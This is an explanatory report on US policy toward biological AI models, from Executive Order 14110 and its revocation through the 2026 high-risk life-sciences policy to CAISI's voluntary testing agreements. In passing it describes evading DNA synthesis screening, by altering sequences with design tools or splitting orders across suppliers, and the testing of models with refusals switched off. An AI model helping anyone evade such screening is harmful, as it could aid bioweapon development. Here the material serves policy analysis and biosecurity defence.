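# US policy on biological AI models since the revocation of Executive Order 14110

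## What the 2023 order required, and what its revocation ended

Biological AI models are AI models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict protein shapes, judge the effects of mutations and design new molecules. Someone with bad intentions might also use them to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Since 2023, the US government has been working out what, if anything, it should require of the models' developers.

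The US government's first policy on biological AI models came in Executive Order 14110, a set of presidential instructions to federal agencies that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. One clause required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained large biological models. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended that requirement. Officials, a congressional commission and outside researchers have since argued over what should replace it. The administration prefers restricting dangerous experiments to restricting computational models. Others want federal testing by agreement with developers, better biological data and standards first, or legal duties for developers. The 2023 order is the baseline for all these positions, but it did less in practice than its text suggests.

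### Biological models and language models

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on trillions of words of text. A biological AI model also learns from long strings, but their letters stand for either the four bases of DNA or the twenty amino acids that make up most proteins. The research group Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred such models for *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* and found that they often use the transformer, the network design behind chatbots. A chatbot answers a question about a protein in English, while a biological model returns a new sequence, a predicted three-dimensional structure or a score.

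Suppose a clinic reads a patient's gene and finds one changed letter. The doctor needs to know whether the change is harmless or breaks the protein the gene encodes. A model trained on many natural proteins can estimate this because it has learned which changes evolution tolerates. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' account of a large protein model, reports that researchers have used an earlier model in the same family for this task. Newer models do more. For example, ESMFold2, which Biohub released in 2026, helps scientists design proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common first step towards a medicine.

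Chatbots and biological design tools also pose different risks, according to analysts at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. A malicious person might use a chatbot to gather information and plan, and a biological design tool to design a pathogen or alter a known dangerous sequence so that safety checks miss it. Most biological models are much less worrying. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article, called for mandatory governance but held that only "a narrow set of advanced biological models" warranted oversight. That set is hard to define, and the order used a numerical threshold to do it.

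### The reporting duty

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Section 4.2(b) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), set two thresholds. The duty covered "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, and any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold one thousand times lower.

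The order does not explain the 10^23 threshold. Biological models use far less compute than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them. Epoch AI estimated the largest biological model in its survey at roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model three years older.

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions and keep them up to date. The two thresholds applied only until the Secretary wrote them.

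A company above either line owed the government information on these points:

- its current and planned training work, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behavior, and what the company had done in response.

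The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Most of that list was plainly written for chatbots, since a protein model cannot look for software vulnerabilities.

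The order required reports on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on "broad data" and useful "across a wide range of contexts". A model that handles only proteins does not easily fit that definition. Yet section 4.2(b) covered any model above the compute threshold, so the developer of a mid-sized protein model could have argued either that it had to report or that it did not.

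This was only a duty to report, and companies did not need permission to train or release anything. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, the order never required companies to run specific evaluations or report specific capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) agrees that testing was optional, but adds that a company with no tests to report risked looking irresponsible to its regulator, which put some pressure on companies to test. The government mainly gained early warning of advanced models. Before the order, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), officials typically learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it to the public.

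A president cannot demand company records by executive order alone, so this part of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defense. The Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what US industry can do. An earlier order had delegated that power to Commerce, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. In a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau reasoned that the armed forces will depend on AI, so the government must know who is building it and how safe it is. Its examples were aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software. The bureau's reasoning involved biology only through the concern that hostile states or terrorists might use AI to develop weapons.

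Epoch AI noticed early that the word "primarily" left a gap in the biological threshold. Galactica, a 2022 language model, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included large protein and gene databases. It probably fell outside the threshold because most of its data was ordinary text. Epoch AI added that developers could train a general model with 10^25 operations on every known protein sequence, about seven billion in all, without having to report it, because biology would be a small share of its data and its compute would be below the general threshold. Such a model might match or outperform a smaller specialist model that developers did have to report.

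### The order's other biological measures

Section 4.4 contained most of the remaining provisions. It aimed to find out how large the danger was and to guard the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule.

Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department was to tell the president which types of model posed a risk and recommend how to regulate their training, publication and use. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on models trained on biological data, including whether the government's own pathogen datasets were safe to use for training. Section 4.7 required agencies to review their data for material that could help someone build such weapons.

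The second aim concerned nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA and RNA check orders and the customers who place them for signs of danger. Screening had been voluntary in the United States. The executive order required the White House science office to write a screening framework within 180 days. Within another 180 days, every agency that funds life-science research had to require its grantees to buy only from suppliers that follow the framework. Homeland Security was to stress-test the system and report each year.

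CSET welcomed the screening rule but noted that, while it would cover most biological research, it would not apply to a lone attacker who takes no federal money. Closing that gap would require Congress to pass a law.

### The proposed rule left biology out

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting duty a standing regulation. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any large training run under way or planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the targets as "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers".

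The proposed rule covers only training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. It omits the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The request for comments says in one sentence that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey", but gives no date for the survey and no reason for treating these models separately.

The reporting rule appears never to have been finalized. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, listed it as not finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. The order behind the rule was revoked two months later.

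### Did anyone report a biological model?

Commerce used its power once. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce did not name the companies in its Federal Register notice, and their answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act. In that notice, published eight months after the survey, Commerce still referred to a separate survey for biological models, so the first survey probably did not target those models.

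There were few models to report. As of July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* identified no model officially reported to exceed 10^26 operations and only one that outside researchers estimated to exceed the biological threshold. That was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model made by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. Epoch AI estimated that it took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. A US reporting requirement would probably not have applied to its makers, since Commerce's draft rule covered only US persons and organizations.

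The better candidate is ESM3, which its American developers introduced in 2024. They said its training used more than 10^24 operations, at least ten times the threshold, and that they believed no biological model had used more. Biohub's *ESM3* includes a pledge to keep people in government informed but mentions no report under the order. The official documents do not show whether the developers filed one.

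Epoch AI counted over a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold and found that training compute in the field had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would soon have applied to a fair number of laboratories, including some academic ones.

### Five kinds of instrument

How much a revocation destroys depends on what kind of legal instrument each measure was. Five kinds matter for biological models.

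| Instrument | Who makes it and whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs it; it can bind anyone | Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it reaches its own expiry date |
| Regulation | An agency writes it under a power from a statute, normally after public comment; it binds whoever it covers | The agency repeals it, normally after another round of comment |
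| Executive order | The president signs it; it binds federal agencies | Any president can revoke it in a day |
| Funding condition | An agency attaches it to federal money; it binds only those who take the money | The agency changes its terms, or the recipient stops taking the money |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a company agree on it; it generally creates no duty that a court would enforce | Either side walks away |

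An executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority, as LawAI, a legal research group, noted of a later AI order. It can only tell agencies how to use the powers and money that Congress has already given them. Some orders do not require companies to do anything. In June 2026 Trump signed one that the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026), in *Five Things*, described as "all optional". It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

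The 10^23 threshold never rose above the third row of the table, so it never became a binding definition. A definition is binding, as the term is used here, if it is in a statute or regulation in force and attaches an enforceable duty or prohibition to whatever meets it. The Commerce Department could have written one for biological models at any time in the order's fifteen months, but it proposed one only for general models.

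### What lapsed and what did not

The revocation required no vote or notice period. It immediately ended the instruction to the Commerce Department to require reports, both interim thresholds, and the orders to other agencies to finish their remaining biological work. From that day, no developer of a biological model had to report to the federal government under the order.

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and, according to a later revision of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), to rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. This instruction was needed because revoking Biden's order had not cancelled the agencies' finished work. Guidance documents, signed contracts and grant terms stand until the agency withdraws them or they expire.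 The Commerce Department's AI testing institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also continued, and compute thresholds in other laws never depended on the order.

A final reporting rule would have had the same protection. If Commerce had finished it in 2024, the new administration would have had to repeal it through the normal process, and companies might have kept filing quarterly notices in the meantime. The rule did not cover biological models, so finishing it would have made no difference to them.

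The revocation also left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so the obstacle to a new survey is policy rather than law. As long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the act in force, a Secretary of Commerce could survey developers of biological models under the same power that the bureau used in January 2024.

The requirement that federally funded researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders lost its presidential backing in January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. In May he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. According to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, this order renewed the funding condition. The new order also called for a revised screening framework by that August, but the new screening policy dates from 2026.

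## The administration's view: restrict dangerous experiments, not computational models

The Trump administration has restricted certain experiments and foreign partnerships but has mostly left developers free to train whatever biological AI models they like. This approach rests on Executive Order 14292, which covers pathogens and the laboratories that handle them and does not mention AI; the AI Action Plan of July 2025; and a research policy dated 20 July 2026. None of these documents contains a long argument for leaving models alone. Officials give their reasons only in passing, and some outside writers have explained them more fully.

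### Why restrict the experiment and not the model

A biological design on a computer harms no one until somebody makes it. The Action Plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), warns that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Its main remedy is to catch those people when they try to buy DNA. ChinaTalk, a newsletter outside government, is more explicit that AI designs "still need to pass through the physical world". IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes made-to-order DNA as the most promising place to intervene, because an order identifies both the sequence and the buyer.

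A recent experiment suggests how hard it is to turn a design into a working organism. Researchers trained AI on 14,266 genomes from one group of viruses that infect bacteria, then had it design new ones. They built 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, takes this as a sign that biologists still cannot predict a virus's behavior from its genome. He adds that the researchers chose an easy target, because they would have had very few examples to train on if they had wanted an animal virus that spreads well between people.

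The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Sixteen working viruses from one project is a lot, and a laboratory that can afford to build a few hundred candidates can accept 269 failures. But it still has to build the candidates, and the administration wants to control that step.

Officials also fear slowing American science while rivals such as China move ahead. The Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so the objection was at least partly to rules that might have followed the reporting duty. Both remarks are about AI in general, however, and the Plan does not estimate the burden of that duty. For biological models the burden was probably close to zero because so few crossed the threshold, though it would have increased as models got larger.

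The government also has more leverage over laboratories than over models, because a laboratory has an address, a lead scientist and, very often, a federal grant, while a model is a file that people can copy. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out the principles of the 2026 policy in the *Wall Street Journal*. As quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, they are that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risk, and that the government will hold "researchers, institutions and funders" to account. All three concern people and institutions that depend on federal money, and none requires a regulator for software.

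### What the Action Plan does about biology

The White House published the Plan on 23 July 2025. It is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, and it binds no company. Under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity" it has three measures:

1. Institutions that take federal money for scientific research would have to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines that screen both the sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this and no longer rely on voluntary promises.
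2. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would bring officials and companies together to work out how DNA suppliers can share data about suspicious customers.
3. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would build and maintain national security tests for AI with security agencies and research institutions.

The second measure addresses what the Center for Health Security calls split ordering, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence into fragments, orders each from a different company, and then joins them. No single supplier can tell that its fragment is part of a dangerous sequence.

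None of the three measures defines a biological model or puts a duty on anyone who trains one. The screening measure applies to buyers of DNA, whether a person or a model wrote the sequence, and the data-sharing measure concerns the suppliers. The testing measure assigns work to a government office, which has pursued it through voluntary agreements that developers can decline. Elsewhere the Plan calls for testing "frontier AI systems", most of which are language models. The Center for Health Security wanted a very small number of biological models to be treated as equivalent to these systems, but the Plan has no criterion for identifying them.

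### More data for biological models

The Plan does discuss biological models under another heading, "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets", where it aims to improve them. It says that other countries, including adversaries, "have raced ahead of us in amassing vast troves of scientific data". It calls for a White House subcommittee to recommend minimum quality standards for the biological data that developers use in training. It also proposes secure computing facilities at the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, where researchers could work with restricted federal data.

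The Plan proposes to explore sequencing the whole genomes of life on federal lands, "to include all biological domains". It describes the resulting data as a valuable resource for training "future biological foundation models", which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. The Plan would also fund automated laboratories, including biology labs, and reward scientists who publish good datasets. It encourages developers to release models openly but leaves the choice "fundamentally up to the developer".

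The Center for Health Security supports most of this but sees a risk it doesn't cover. An automated laboratory could run thousands of experiments on how well viruses spread or escape immunity, and the results would be ideal training data for a dangerous model. The Center wants the sequencing program to exclude potential pandemic pathogens, or at least restrict access to their data. Researchers have proposed access tiers for this, ranging from fully open data to data that only vetted users may see. The Center also doubts that the government should pay for a huge genome collection and then publish it, since adversaries could train models on it too.

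This criticism is hard for the administration to dismiss, because the Center accepts the administration's own method. It would make controlled access a condition of federal funding or government-funded computing, just as officials use funding conditions to restrict laboratories. The proposal would limit access to a small part of the data and would not restrict models.

### Executive Order 14292

Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on 5 May 2025. The order targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, in one of seven listed ways, and that could have significant consequences for society.

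The order required agencies to stop funding such research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with weak oversight. Iran is also named in the White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security* (2025). Within the United States, agencies had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, which OSTP had 120 days to write. Every life-science grant and contract was to carry new terms, including a possible penalty of up to five years without federal life-science funding.

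A 2024 policy on risky biological research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, one day after Trump signed the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had already drawn up procedures to comply with it. On 7 May, NIH withdrew its notice on implementing the policy and stopped taking applications for dangerous gain-of-function research.

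NIH then reviewed the research it was already funding. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, says the government paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had welcomed parts of the order when it came out but warned that it could harm research that protects Americans from disease.

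### The July 2026 policy

The replacement arrived long after the 120 days had run out. OSTP approved it on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July. In the 12-page *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) bars federal money for any research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of these outcomes:

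1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (microbes made of molecules that are mirror images of the natural ones);
2. weakening a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
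6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm product and an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

Whether research is restricted depends mostly on this second test. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, but the new one covers any microbe or infectious material that can harm a living thing. Read literally, that includes a virus that infects only bacteria, since bacteria are alive. Changing which bacteria such a virus infects would achieve the fifth outcome, and the work can legally be funded only because nobody expects it to harm society.

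#### The review path

Suppose a virologist at a state university wants an NIH grant to study how a bat virus attaches to human cells. She must first decide whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. "Potential" means that experts in the field would expect a more than trivial likelihood of one of the outcomes. A university official certifies the application.

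If she answers "neither", the proposal goes forward as usual, although a new federal review board may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. If she thinks the work might qualify, she and a university committee of at least five life scientists write a first analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. If NIH then wants to fund the project, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The assessment and plan go to the review board, a single independent body for the whole government, which is meant to answer within 90 days.

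The board must confirm that the research does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that meets the definition is not allowed, even with a safety plan. The policy allows faster review in declared emergencies and for work critical to national security. Once the grant begins, the university committee checks the project every year. If the virologist later thinks her work may meet the definition, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

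#### Penalties, and whom the policy binds

A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a lawyer's briefing for research institutions, explains that this term comes from the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who obtain federal money by deception. A false answer on the form could therefore lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

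The policy applies to scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, institutions that receive them, and the agencies that provide them. As a condition of funding, a university with any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, including work funded by companies or charities, and report the risky private projects to its main federal funder each year. Baer counts this among the policy's most consequential features. The university only has to find and report risky privately funded work. The policy encourages it to prevent dangerous experiments of this kind but does not forbid them.

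#### How scientists received it

ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard" and should not impede basic or applied research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

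Many scientists found the standard unclear. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the broad definitions could shut down work the country needs for future outbreaks.

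These complaints point to a weakness in the administration's case. Officials reject rules for models partly because bureaucracy slows American science, yet they have imposed written attestations, university committees, a national board and annual audits on experimental biologists. A supporter can answer that an experiment with a live virus, unlike a training run, can start a pandemic. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it does not show that a light requirement for a few model developers, such as the old reporting requirement, would slow anyone down much.

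Much still depends on agency guidance. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish it, a period that ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180. In a notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH kept every flagged project on pause until the guidance and the review board were in place. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

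### The in silico clause

The policy has one short paragraph on in silico research, which is done entirely by computer. The policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research, even if the idea for the agent came from a computer. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption, for which the drafters give no reason, expressly includes developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents.

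Three cases show where the line falls.

The policy does not prohibit a university laboratory with an NIH grant from training a model on DNA, including the genomes of dangerous viruses, regardless of the model's size or capabilities. Evo 2, a DNA model from February 2025, took 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train, according to the Center for Health Security. That is more than twenty times the threshold in the 2023 order, but the amount of computation does not affect whether the new policy allows the training.

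The foreign exception could still apply to the laboratory. It is the only ground for forbidding a computational project, and it depends on who takes part and where. Federal money cannot support life-science research in a country of concern, or research abroad by a listed institution or person. If the laboratory trains its model jointly with an institute in such a country, it may lose its funding, even if the model only predicts crop yields.

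**Designing a novel agent on a computer.** The same laboratory now asks the model for the genome of a respiratory virus that existing vaccines would not stop. A real virus of this kind would clearly produce the second outcome on the list, but the exemption covers the design as long as it is only a sequence in a file.

The policy's text leaves some doubt about whether computational work needs review. The harms to society it recognizes include "an information hazard", which is information that is dangerous for people to have. A published recipe for a vaccine-resistant virus seems a textbook example. The phrase "not prohibited" could also leave room for review, since the policy does not prohibit potentially dangerous research either and only sends it to the board. But review probably does not apply, because both definitions require research "with a biological agent" and a computer file is not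 a biological agent. Agencies could settle the question in their guidance.

**Proposing to build that agent.** The exemption ends when the laboratory applies for money to order the DNA and grow the virus. No agency may fund the project, because it seeks a listed outcome and could do great harm. If the risk were smaller or less certain, the proposal would go to the review board. The rule applies to the proposal, so the check comes before anyone has made anything.

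Wain-Hobson is delighted with this last rule, but he overstates it when he writes that the policy "prohibits the transposition of AI assisted design into real life pathogens". The policy prohibits only federal funding for that step, and only for designs that meet the definition. A company with no federal money could take the file from the second case and try to build the virus without breaking this policy, although other laws might stop it.

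A virus can also be designed in one place and built in another. A funded laboratory may publish its model or a sequence, and a stranger may do the remaining work. The exemption works best when the person who designs a virus would also build it and depends on a federal grant. It does much less about the malicious outsider the Action Plan addresses. To stop that person, the administration is relying on DNA suppliers to spot the order.

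The clause ends with a promise that OSTP will convene officials from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The group can monitor and discuss, but the policy gives it no power to demand information from a developer or to stop a project. This is a smaller task than Nextgov reported when it described the group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use AI in biology.

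### What the 2024 policy said about models

This policy replaced the US government's *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, which was less strict about experiments and slightly stricter about models. Under the earlier policy, the government could still fund the riskiest experiments if a department-level review found that the benefits justified the risks. DURC stands for dual use research of concern, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends, and PEPP stands for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

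The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research that could produce computational models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. It advised them to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share results and datasets responsibly. This advice applied regardless of who funded the research. The policy defined models of concern by what they make possible, whereas the 2023 order had used an amount of computing.

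The passage was voluntary guidance and appeared in a part of the document about research outside the policy's scope. The 2026 policy has no equivalent. A university deciding how to handle a powerful virus-design model no longer has that federal advice, though it now has an assurance that the work is not prohibited.

That is a small legal change, since neither policy put an enforceable duty on a model developer because of what the model could do. The practical change could be larger, because university committees pay attention to federal advice even when it is optional. In 2024, a committee that wanted to question a modeling project could have cited that passage.

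### Work without federal money

The most common objection to this approach is that it doesn't cover people who can work without government funding. Scientists raised this objection before the current policy existed. In a *New York Times* article that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarizes, supporters of the 2024 policy asked Congress to extend it to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, "regardless of funding source". They also wanted rules for AI and other computational tools that make it easier to create toxins and designer microbes.

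The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found in May 2025 that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. The main exception is a program that controls who may hold certain listed pathogens and toxins. The 2026 policy narrows this gap for privately funded work at federally funded universities, but barely affects start-ups that rely on investors' money. It "strongly encourage[s]" such companies to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could count against them if they ever seek federal funds or contracts, so companies that never plan to seek either can ignore it.

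The administration acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by Americans. If Congress wrote such a law using the policy's current definitions, it would extend the ban on dangerous experiments to private laboratories but still not restrict the training of models.

Trump's order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. That deadline fell on 1 November 2025. The footnote, written more than eight months later, assigns the matter to an interagency working group, which will explore what regulations or laws might be needed.

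## The case for federal testing by agreement with developers

Some biosecurity researchers want the government to find out what biological AI models can do before it writes any rules for them. Restricting experiments does not provide that information. Developers would agree to let federal experts test their most capable models, and the results would show whether rules were needed and what they should cover. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, have each proposed a version of this approach.

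The administration already has testing agreements with five companies through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. All five are best known for general-purpose models, and the two groups want CAISI to test a few specialized biological models as well.

### Why measure first

The Center made its case in March 2025, when the White House was collecting public comments for the AI Action Plan. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) argued in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* that requiring outside testing can help an industry if there is a standard to meet. But nobody can show that a model meets a standard without a reliable way to measure it, so they wanted the government to develop measurement methods before standards.

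They also wanted the government to say which dangers matter most. AI companies had told the Center that they would welcome this. Without such guidance, a company afraid of missing something may run dozens of slow and expensive tests, many of them for minor hazards. The Center would start from the events that could kill people on a national or global scale, work out which model capabilities would make them more likely, and build tests for those capabilities. Experts it brought together in 2024 identified seven such capabilities, including designing new virus subtypes that evade immunity and traits that help a pathogen spread within or between species.

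Testers can ask a chatbot questions about virology, but a DNA model does not answer in words, so Hopkins and colleagues conclude that question-based tests cannot work on biological models. Government testers could instead use some of the tests that developers already use to measure quality. For example, if a developer checks how well its model predicts which mutations a protein can tolerate, a government tester could run the same check on a protein from a dangerous virus.

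Other tests have no scientific use, so developers are unlikely to write them. For example, a scientist designing medicines has no reason to find out whether a model's designs can evade a DNA supplier's screening. This is a good argument for a government role, especially because the results of such a test would be useful to an attacker and few university laboratories are equipped to keep them secret.

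Hopkins and colleagues also expect testing to be good for business. They cite major American suppliers of custom DNA, which backed voluntary screening, found government guidance useful and now lead the market. The comparison is weaker for biological models. DNA suppliers have paying customers, and federal funding rules gave many of those customers a reason to prefer suppliers that screen. The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners give Evo 2 away, so a good safety report might improve their reputation but would not bring them sales.

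### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The office's main work stayed much the same, and it still evaluates advanced models for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

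Under the new mandate, CAISI is industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that CAISI assesses foreign models, helps write voluntary standards and coordinates tests with the Defense and Energy Departments. It cannot force developers to do anything and has no statute of its own. By May 2026, members of Congress had drafted bills to make it permanent, but none had passed.

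CAISI depends on NIST for its budget. For fiscal year 2026 the White House proposed cutting NIST's funding by $325 million, nearly 30 percent, and reportedly eliminating almost 500 jobs. CSIS thought that CAISI would probably escape the worst of the cuts because the Action Plan relies on it. But the government already struggles to hire AI researchers, whom companies pay very well, and layoffs elsewhere at NIST would make that harder. Funding proposals in Congress have also been small. According to Hopkins and colleagues, a 2024 bill to put the institute into law would have authorized between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, enough for only a handful of specialists.

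Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as the office's director after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

CAISI can draw on other agencies' biological expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. Its members include the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, which employ many more biologists than an office of AI testers could. The taskforce continued after the change of administration, and its experts regularly comment on CAISI's tests.

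The first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before and after release, including in classified settings.

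Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This matters for biology because when a model refuses to help with a virus, the tester learns only that the refusal works. With the refusal switched off, the tester can see what help the model could give someone who stole it or got around its safeguards.

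Meta is not on the list of participants, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American laboratory now takes part. Biohub and the Arc Institute, which develop the ESM and Evo models, are not on it either. Google DeepMind has an agreement and makes biological models, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so the agreement might allow the government to test one. However, the announcement doesn't mention biology or biological models, and refers throughout to frontier or commercial AI.

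### What CAISI has tested

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. NIST gave the total but did not list the evaluations. The public knows about only some of them, partly because the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not provide for public transparency about testing.

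In late 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published tests of two language models, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. In 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CAISI may have tested a specialized biological model without announcing it, but it does not seem to have had a program for testing such models in 2025, since both the Center and CSIS were then urging it to start one. The Center wanted it to "develop a process" for deciding which biological models to evaluate.

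Evo 2's safety evaluation came from outside the government, from Jassi Pannu, a senior scholar at the Center for Health Security. At least one nonprofit developer, then, has let an outside expert look for dangerous abilities in its model without any law requiring it. One case does not show that other developers would agree, but it suggests that CAISI could secure some testing agreements by asking.

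### Two efforts that began in 2024

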